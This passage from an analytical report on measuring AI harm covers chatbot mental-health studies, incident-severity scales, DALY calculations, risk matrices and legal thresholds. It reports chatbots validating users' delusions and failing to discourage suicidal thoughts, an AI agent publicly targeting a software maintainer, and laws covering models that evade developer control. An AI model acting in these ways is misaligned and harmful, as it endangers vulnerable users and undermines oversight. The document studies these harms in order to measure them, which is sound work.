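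*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. For 21 days, some participants chatted with the companion chatbot Replika, and the others played word games such as Wordle. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with people among the 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming.

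Three or four weeks may be too short for harm to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with people. The study covers the right users over a more realistic period, but it did not randomly assign chatbot use, and 63 percent of participants did not return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, but that correction depends on assumptions about people they could not observe.

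These studies were also far too small to detect the illness in scenario A, where one user in 10,000 has an extra episode of severe depression during the year. Among 981 people followed for a full year, that rate would produce about 0.1 extra episodes. A trial can therefore show no average harm even if the product makes thousands of people seriously ill.

### What 185 reports can establish

Case reports are better for finding rare, severe harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Two clinicians read each report, and a third settled disagreements.

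| Outcome described in the report | Reports out of 185 |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 105 |
| Delusions | 102 |
| Relationship breakdown | 61 |
| Hospital admission | 39 |
| Job loss | 31 |
| Suicide | 4 |

In 50 of the 102 reports of delusions, the chatbot validated the person's beliefs. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious.

Hospital admissions appear in 21 percent of the 185 reports, but this figure does not estimate the risk to an average user. Everyone in the sample chose to report harm, and nobody knows how many users with similar experiences did not report them. Nobody checked the reports against medical records. Morrin and colleagues therefore present them as an early warning, not as evidence of how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Sixty reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so some of these people might have become ill again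 without using a chatbot.

The study also helps in choosing measures, because it shows which outcomes clinicians can identify consistently. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 1.00 for suicide, 0.74 for hospital admission, 0.52 for delusions and 0.35 for whether the person had a new mental illness. The outcomes that matter most for attribution were among the hardest to judge from a short written account.

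The answers also depended on who wrote the report. Isolation appeared in 84 percent of the reports by other people and 31 percent of those by users. Relatives may notice withdrawal that the user does not recognise, or they may write only about the worst cases. An assessor who uses both kinds of report should give separate totals.

### Distressed users and users harmed by the product

OpenAI has access to users' conversations, which outside researchers lack. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of active users who show warning signs in a given week. The last column multiplies these shares by 800 million weekly users, a figure OpenAI had reported a month earlier, according to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues.

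| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These rows do not add up to the number of people in distress, because some users belong in more than one.

The signs are rare, so even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose 700 in every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can change its figures significantly.

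Even a perfect detector would measure how many users are in distress, not how many the product has harmed. Distress counts as harm only to the extent that it exceeds what the same people would have had without the product.

Suppose 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, compared with 1,400 in every million similar people who do not use the chatbot. The difference is 100 per million, one-fifteenth of the rate among users. Part of that difference might exist because suicidal people seek out chatbots. It is also a net figure, like the extra suicides in scenario A, so it does not show how many people the chatbot harmed and how many it helped.

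OpenAI's October figures count a user whom ChatGPT directed to a crisis line in the same way as one whose plan it encouraged. The company reports separately on the quality of replies, and estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesirable ones by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is good evidence that the model behaved better by OpenAI's own standards, but reply quality is only a proxy for what happened to users. The clinicians who judged replies for the company also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

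### Ten incidents and a severity scale

Companies and regulators often use severity ratings to decide which incidents to investigate. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether this works. They wrote criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten real or alleged cases.

An assessor using their framework works through eight criteria:

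1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses?
3. Is it a type that needs immediate action, such as help with a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should treat them as one?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and did the severity reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
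6. Has it spread across borders?
7. Has it done irreversible damage in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a wider weakness?

An incident that reaches level 4 and crosses borders should lead to escalation, meaning a coordinated international response. A lesser incident may lead to an alert, and the assessor discards incidents that lead to neither.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
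| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Discard |
| Military targeting with AI | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a future school shooter | Discard |
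| Russian influence campaign | Escalate |
| Disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the cyber-espionage. It was harder to apply to psychological harm, because the "incident" was a pattern across several companies' chatbots, with reports of hospital admissions and deaths but no single starting event. To show the scale, Gomez and colleagues cite about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. But that number is based on OpenAI's figure of 0.07 percent of users, which covers only psychosis and mania. The group with signs of suicidal thinking is separate and about twice as large.

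On the written severity scale, the psychological harm scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. One reason was that the scale had no descriptions that fitted distress or emotional dependence, so the assessors could not score the main harm directly. The other was that it had no rule for combining categories, so any number of level 3 scores remained level 3. The deepfakes also scored no higher than level 3, although users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak.

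Adding the scores would not be a good solution, because it would count one harm three times if three categories each reflect the same person's breakdown. But using only the highest score leaves out real harm if one category reflects users' distress and another the loss of their savings.

A single distressing conversation falls far below the threshold, and it is usually impossible to say whether the user would have become ill without it. Criterion 4 let the assessors group all the conversations as one incident with a common cause, and Gomez and colleagues report that the combined severity then triggered escalation. This conflicts with their other finding that no category reached level 4, which their rule requires, when they used the scale's written descriptions. The decision to escalate must therefore have relied on a broader judgement of severity. Grouping shows the extent of the harm, but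 the severity scale still lacks a description of psychological harm.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* originally scored ten types of harm from 1 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) lists the ten, which include physical harm, financial harm, and harm to privacy and democracy, but not psychological harm. MIT has since added Psychological Harm as one of 13 categories, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". An AI model assigns the levels by reading reports in the AI Incident Database. The tracker can now record a chatbot user's breakdown as a harm in its own right. However, it still rates one incident at a time, and MIT warns that it does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events.

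### Monitoring a standing harm

Psychological harm from chatbots is often a standing harm, which continues across a large population with no single incident to mark its start or end. Gomez and colleagues point out that this is a problem even for a framework that groups incidents. Because the harm is always present and international, it always meets the framework's criteria, and regulators would have to either respond to a permanent alert or turn it off.

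They propose monitoring changes instead. Banks expect some fraud every month and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, an AI company could measure the usual rate of psychological crises among its users and report when the rate rises suddenly, keeps increasing or crosses a fixed limit.

Companies first have to agree on which psychological harms to count. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis, while Anthropic has studied conversations that could "disempower" users, a different but overlapping problem. Companies then have to measure these harms continuously, instead of publishing occasional snapshots, before they or a regulator can set tolerances. A company that sets its own baseline could choose a lenient one, so the data should ideally come from several developers.

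The method has a serious weakness when the baseline is already bad. A chatbot that drives 1,000 people into crisis every month will never trigger an alarm for a rising rate. The fixed limit in Gomez and colleagues' proposal can deal with this if it is based on how much harm is acceptable rather than how much is normal.

Total harm can also grow while the rate of harm falls. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often chatbots responded badly to US users who wanted support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A response counted as bad if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

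| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

A user seeking support was therefore less likely to get a bad response in 2025, but 1.6 million more conversations included one. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", which describes the chatbots' behaviour fairly but is misleading about the total number of conversations affected. They recommend always publishing the underlying estimates with the label. For the same reason, a company could set one tolerance for the rate of bad responses and another for the number of people affected, with separate figures for teenagers and other vulnerable groups.

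The estimates of bad responses are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations. OpenAI says error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. The direction of change is more reliable, since an error that affects both years equally cancels out. But when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in all four totals, they found only a 59 percent probability of the "mitigating" pattern and a 10 percent probability that both use and the rate of harm rose. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

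Counting incidents from the news would have been worse. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but a few of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users. Using their software, the researchers estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

Any monitoring system also has to keep its detector constant. If a company improves its software and detects twice as many suicidal users, the measured rate will double even if the true rate hasn't changed. Running the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations would show how much of the rise is real.

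### Converting scenario A

Diagnosed episodes are the most practical measure for scenario A, because they convert directly into DALYs. In the Global Burden of Disease study's 2013 set of disability weights, a severe episode of major depression has a weight of 0.658. The 2,000 episodes each last half a year, so the loss is

2,000 × 0.658 × 0.5 = 658 DALYs.

The 2010 weight was 0.655. Using it would change the total by only 3 DALYs, but an assessor should still state which edition a weight comes from.

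The calculation assumes that the chatbot caused all 2,000 episodes. In Scenario A, this is given, because the episodes are described as "extra", but a real assessor would have to establish it. Suppose a survey finds 2,000 more episodes among users than among the same number of non-users, and further research shows that half of the difference exists because people who are becoming depressed seek out companion chatbots. The product then caused only 1,000 episodes, and the loss falls to 1,000 × 0.658 × 0.5 = 329 DALYs.

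The chatbot might also worsen an existing depression. A moderate episode has a weight of 0.396, so if a user goes from moderate to severe depression, the added harm is only the difference between the two weights.

| Assumption about the episodes | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot caused all 2,000 | 2,000 × 0.658 × 0.5 | 658 |
| The chatbot caused half of them | 1,000 × 0.658 × 0.5 | 329 |
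| All 2,000 users would have had moderate depression anyway | 2,000 × (0.658 − 0.396) × 0.5 | 262 |
| The chatbot caused all 2,000, and each lasts a year | 2,000 × 0.658 × 1 | 1,316 |

The 10 suicides add another 500 DALYs if each victim loses 50 years of life, as in the earlier comparison of deaths with life years. This brings the total to 1,158, and depression accounts for more than half of the harm in scenario A. If the chatbot caused only half of the episodes and half of the suicides, the total is 579 DALYs, still almost ten times the 60 expected from the triage tool in scenario B.

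The share of episodes the chatbot caused also affects the total more than the exact disability weight does. The 2013 surveys gave an uncertainty range of 0.477 to 0.807 for severe depression, or 477 to 807 DALYs. If the chatbot caused only half of the episodes, the total falls to 329 DALYs, well below the bottom of that range. An assessor who can fund only one more study should therefore choose one with a comparison group.

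## Building a scale of severity levels

An assessor who knows how many people a chatbot made ill, and for how long, can calculate the harm in DALYs, but often nobody has these figures. If a fault in the software that balances a national power grid could kill anywhere from 300 to 3,000 people, an estimate of 1,340 would be falsely precise. Many assessments therefore use ordered severity levels, such as "minor" and "catastrophic", so the assessor only has to decide which level a scenario reaches.

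*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. It rates both severity and likelihood in broad levels, because exact numbers for unprecedented events would be falsely precise and people can often choose a level when they could not defend a number. Levels also let assessors record harms that have no natural unit, such as damage to democratic institutions. But a level contains less information than the estimate behind it, so an assessor who thinks a fault could kill 300 to 3,000 people should also record that range.

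### Four steps

The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026) is a useful precedent because it applies one scale to everything from floods to terrorism. It is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains how officials place 95 risks on five levels of impact: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic.

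A severity scale needs defined dimensions of harm. The UK's National Risk Register uses seven: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm, then combine the scores into one.

The rule for combining scores across dimensions can matter more than the choice of dimensions. An older edition of the UK government's risk register, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, scored five dimensions (deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact) and took the mean. Suppose a gas leak scores 5 for deaths, 3 for injuries and 0 for everything else. Its mean is 1.6, so an event that kills many people looks minor. In the 2026 register, the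 most severe consequences drive the score, which would put the leak near 5. That rule has the opposite weakness, because a war that scores 5 on every dimension may rate no higher than the leak.

Designers usually make each severity level several times larger than the one below, because disasters vary in size by factors of thousands or millions. Multiplying by ten, for example, gives levels of 1–9 deaths, 10–99, 100–999 and so on. Levels of equal width (1–100 deaths, 101–200 and so on) would put nearly every large disaster in the top level. Every possible outcome, including no harm, should belong to exactly one level.

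Each severity level should have a description that raters can check, such as "at least 1,000 people leave their homes for a week", rather than one that leaves them to guess, such as "serious disruption". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" in the UK's National Risk Register means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

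Raters also need to know which version of an event to rate. Otherwise, one person will picture a local power cut and another a national blackout. British officials rate the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population has symptoms.

The description should also state what the scale does not cover. The register's five levels apply only to acute risks, meaning events with a beginning and an end. The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, and it assesses chronic risks by a separate method. An ongoing harm such as depression among chatbot users would therefore need a different scale.

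Designers should test the scale by having several people rate the same cases independently and then compare their answers. If half of them call an outage "moderate" and half call it "significant", the designers can ask which words each group relied on and rewrite them. In Britain, panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the government's ratings before publication. Such a challenge can change a level. For example, the government raised its rating for the loss of drinking water to 5 after further analysis of the effects on essential services.

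### Six levels from a Fibonacci product

Wisakanto and colleagues' scale has six Harm Severity Levels. They set the boundaries for deaths with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on). The upper limit of each level is a product that starts with the eighth number, 21:

upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

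- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, or about 3.5 million
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, or about 503 million

Each level starts at the rounded upper limit of the level below it. The formula would put the upper limit of level 6, the top level, at about 117 billion deaths, many times the world's population, so that level has no upper limit in practice.

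The multiple between levels grows from 34 to 144. Wisakanto and colleagues justify this by the way AI harms can cascade from local incidents to global ones, but they also chose where to start in the Fibonacci sequence so that the levels would be practical sizes. The formula is therefore a convenient way to set boundaries, and it is not evidence that severity changes in kind at 39,270 deaths. A constant multiple of about 71 would cover the same range with boundaries at 20, 1,400, 100,000, 7 million and 500 million. A disaster that killed 50,000 people would then be at level 3 instead of level 4.

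The scale also has reference examples to help raters who have no intuition for large numbers. A bad multi-car crash is at level 1, a plane crash at level 2, the September 11 attacks at level 3 and the Second World War at level 5. Examples work best when people agree on how harmful they were. Level 4 includes both the Iraq War and Brexit, and a rater who thinks Brexit did more good than harm will learn little from its position.

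### The implied exchange rate

When a scale has a row for deaths and a row for money, anyone can calculate how it trades one against the other:

implied exchange rate = money at the start of a level ÷ deaths at the start of the same level

The result is a price per death, whether or not the designers meant to set one. The table applies this check to Wisakanto and colleagues' scale and also includes their row for people unemployed for a year or more.

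| Level | Deaths from | Damage from | Implied rate per death | Unemployed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 |
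| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

Four of the six levels imply $10 million per death, fairly close to the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses. This consistency is deliberate, since Wisakanto and colleagues set the deaths first and then translated them into equivalent amounts of other harms.

Three entries break the pattern:

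- **$40 billion at level 4.** At $10 million per death, 40,000 deaths correspond to $400 billion, so the table has probably lost a zero. As printed, a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would be "devastating". At $10 million per death, that damage is equivalent to 5,000 deaths, which belongs at level 3.
- **$400 trillion at level 6.** The pattern would give $5,000 trillion. That is more than all the wealth in the world, which may explain the lower figure, but the paper does not discuss the change.
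- **15,000 unemployed at level 5.** The lower levels have about 300 unemployed people for each death, which would give roughly 1 billion here. The printed figure is lower than the one for level 3. A factory closure that put 20,000 people out of work for a year would meet the threshold for both "tragic" and "extreme".

These mistakes are easy to correct, but a rater who uses the table as printed could be wrong by several levels. Designers should spend a few minutes dividing one row by another before anyone uses a scale.

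The check also exposes vague wording. The UK register's "moderate" level pairs 200 deaths with "hundreds of millions" of pounds. The rate at the top of the level is £1 million per death if that phrase means £200 million, and £4.5 million if it means £900 million.

### The scale based on CSET's categories

A second scale has reached more users. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to a later version of CSET's framework for AI harm, so Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed a scale that rates ten categories of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how he used it to rate incidents in the AI Incident Database automatically. MIT's incident tracker grew out of this work. Saeri, Graham and colleagues then adapted the scale for the expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three of the ten categories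 in their version appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
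| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If "casualties" at level 3 means deaths, as the wording of level 2 suggests, then level 3 starts at one death or $1 million. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both levels imply a rate of $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which lowers the rate to $100,000 per death. To keep the rate at $1 million, "catastrophic" financial loss would have to start at $1 trillion.

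Because of the drop, a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody is rated catastrophic, but a pandemic that kills 900,000 people and costs $9 billion is rated only severe. At $10 million per death, the pandemic's deaths alone are equivalent to $9 trillion, 90 times the cost of the cyberattack.

The threshold for catastrophic loss was even lower in a draft that Saeri and colleagues tested with six experts, who talked through their reasoning as they filled in the survey. The draft set it at $10 billion, which implied $10,000 per death. The experts found this too low relative to the other severity levels, and some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion, in line with other work on global catastrophes.

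Saeri and colleagues did not raise the upper limit of "severe", so a loss of $50 billion does not fit any level. They acknowledge the gap and explain that a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without making it much more precise. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap without a sixth level, though it would have made the band wider.

### What 272 experts predicted

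Saeri and colleagues used such a scale in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

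For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. Someone who thought catastrophe had a one in five chance would give it 20 points. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards ("business as usual"), then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

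The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
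| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. With practical efforts, five still had more than a 10 percent chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

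The average severity hides much of what the experts said. The averages for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 points, yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to cause a catastrophe. An expert who splits the points evenly between "minor" and "catastrophic" produces an average of 3.5, as does one who splits them evenly between "substantial" and "severe", but only the first expects any chance of catastrophe, a 50% chance. Averaging also treats the levels as equally far apart, though the scale is ordinal.

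The percentages are more informative, but the 21.5 percent is the chance of any type of harm at that level, not only of AI killing a million people. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, notes on its results page that experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so a loss of $100 billion was enough to reach that level. Anterola and colleagues put the harm from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year. If AI increased that by 4 percent, it would add $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. An expert could reasonably call such an increase likely and still think that mass death from AI is very unlikely.

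Forecasting tournaments that define catastrophe much more strictly have produced much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, from tournaments in which a catastrophe could mean 800 million deaths. The definition may not explain the whole difference. As they acknowledge, specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

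The study also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. This may be because the severity scale had no category for psychological harm, or because the concern ranking included the views of people who were not specialists in that risk.

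### Combining categories that Mylius kept apart

Mylius's severity levels only rank incidents within a category, and he does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. A "severe" privacy breach is worse than a "substantial" one, but neither can be compared with a death. This is a good reply to the complaint that his levels imply strange relative values for different kinds of harm, since on this reading they don't compare harms across categories.

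The reply holds for Mylius's own use of the scale but not for the survey's. To pick the highest level across ten categories, a rater has to assume that a 4 in any category is worse than a 3 in any other. A leak of 2 million people's email addresses rates 4 for privacy because it affects more than 1 million people, while a factory accident that kills 99 people rates 3 for physical harm. Under the highest-level rule, the leak is more severe, which almost nobody would accept.

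Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, one of their descriptions of catastrophe, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They used the best scale they could find, and they think agreeing on equivalent levels would require its own Delphi study. Until then, their results are better evidence about which risks worry experts than about how many people each risk might harm.

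A survey can avoid the problem by asking about each category separately. With ten categories and two sets of assumptions, an expert would have to divide the points 20 times for each risk instead of twice, which is probably too much for 24 risks. A shorter survey could ask only about deaths and financial loss, which are the easiest categories to check against later events. Readers could then apply their own exchange rate between the two.

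### Do raters agree?

A scale is of little use if the level depends on who applies it. Mylius's tool uses the AI model Claude Sonnet to rate incidents. The model first summarises the news reports and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool also records a short reason for each rating, so a person can see where a rating went wrong.

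In spot checks, about 20 percent of severity ratings seemed to be one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, sometimes because the incident reports were thin or inconsistent. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as discrimination, than in those with numbers. A one-point error may not matter much when a loss is close to a boundary, such as $95 million against $105 million. But each level of financial loss up to "severe" covers a hundredfold range, so a two-point error could put a $50,000 fraud in the same level as a $500 million one.

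MIT now reports that the tracker's current classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. An article with the details is forthcoming. The result is encouraging, but its value depends on how often the two experts agree. Choosing the same level 90 percent of the time would mean the classifier is good, while 55 percent would mean the level descriptions need rewriting, whether people or the classifier apply them.

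Simple agreement can also make a rater look more accurate than it is. Suppose 95 of 100 incidents caused no physical harm and five killed people. A program that always answers "negligible" would agree with the experts 95 percent of the time but miss every death. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be zero. A validation study should therefore report kappa for each category and count an error of two levels as worse than an error of one.

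Disagreement in the Delphi study has a different cause, since the experts were predicting events. They differed most about how likely the extreme outcomes were. Clearer descriptions would remove some of that disagreement, but people who share a definition of catastrophe can still disagree about how likely one is.

### Wide bands and risk matrices

In Saeri and colleagues' scale, an accident that kills 100 people and a pandemic that kills 900,000 are both "severe". A safeguard that cut the pandemic's deaths from 900,000 to 1,000 would leave the level unchanged. Splitting the level in two at 10,000 deaths would make this reduction visible, and so would publishing the estimated number of deaths beside the level.

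Assessors lose more detail when they combine severity with likelihood in a risk matrix, a table with one along each side. In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. When more severe harms are less likely, as is common with disasters, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

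Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix has both faults. It combines six severity levels with nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range, to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A scenario at severity level 4 (40,000 to 3.5 million deaths) with a likelihood between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 gets a risk level of 7. Its expected deaths could be anywhere from 400 (0.01 × 40,000) to 350,000 (0.1 × 3.5 million), so two scenarios in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 900.

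The next two scenarios are in the wrong order.

| | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Risk level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty flood warnings | 1 in 8 | 800 | 100 | 7 |
| Attack on a national water supply | 1 in 125 | 3 million | 24,000 | 6 |

The attack gets the lower rating, even though it would kill far more people if it happened and its expected deaths are 240 times as high. Giving catastrophes extra weight, which is how some people defend matrices that depart from expected deaths, can't justify this rating, because the attack is the larger catastrophe.

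The matrix also gives a globally catastrophic scenario a 9 whether its likelihood is 90 percent or 2 percent, so a company could remove nearly all of the risk without changing the rating.

A likelihood rating also depends on the period it covers. British officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but they use two years for malicious acts because threats from attackers change faster. A cyberattack with a 4 percent chance over two years falls in the register's 1–5 percent band. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 10 percent, which is one band higher. The matrix therefore shows the attack as less likely than an accident with the same five-year chance.

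Matrices remain popular because they are quick to read and keep likelihood and severity visible. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario, and they advise against relying on the ratings alone. When the bands have numerical limits, assessors can improve on the ratings by using those limits to calculate the lowest and highest expected deaths for each cell. The cell with the flood warnings runs from 0.1 × 700 = 70 to 1 × 40,000 = 40,000, and the cell with the attack runs from 0.001 × 40,000 = 40 to 0.01 × 3.5 million = 35,000. The ranges overlap almost completely, so assessors cannot tell from the bands which scenario is worse and need a closer estimate of both.

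## Where laws and AI companies draw the line for severe harm

A harm threshold is a level of severity at which somebody must plan for the harm, report it or stop work. California, New York and the European Union have written harm thresholds into law, and several AI companies have put their own into safety policies. These thresholds vary widely. One death can be enough under EU law, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people.

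### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

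- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A $5 billion cyberattack might fall outside the definition if criminals directed the model through every step, because the model would have had human oversight.

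The 50-person threshold mainly determines which risks large developers must plan for. The reporting threshold is sometimes much lower. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes a single death or bodily injury.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The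 act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's text also excludes a fall in share value from property damage. Suppose an AI model, acting on its own, attacks a company and destroys $300 million of equipment and data, and the company's market value then falls by $5 billion. The damage under the Act is $300 million, well below the threshold.

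### "Serious" harm in European law

The EU AI Act has no numbers in its definition. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
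- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what "serious" means for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it threatens the person's life, puts them in hospital or impairs a function of the body. The list also includes "serious psychological disease", meaning one that keeps a person from significant life activities. Most of the severe depression in scenario A would probably qualify.

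The Act does not require an infringement of rights to be serious, but the European Commission's guidance would have companies report only significant interference "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. For property damage, the main test is whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage should also exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, which is €50 for a €1,000 delivery robot and €100,000 for a €2 million machine.

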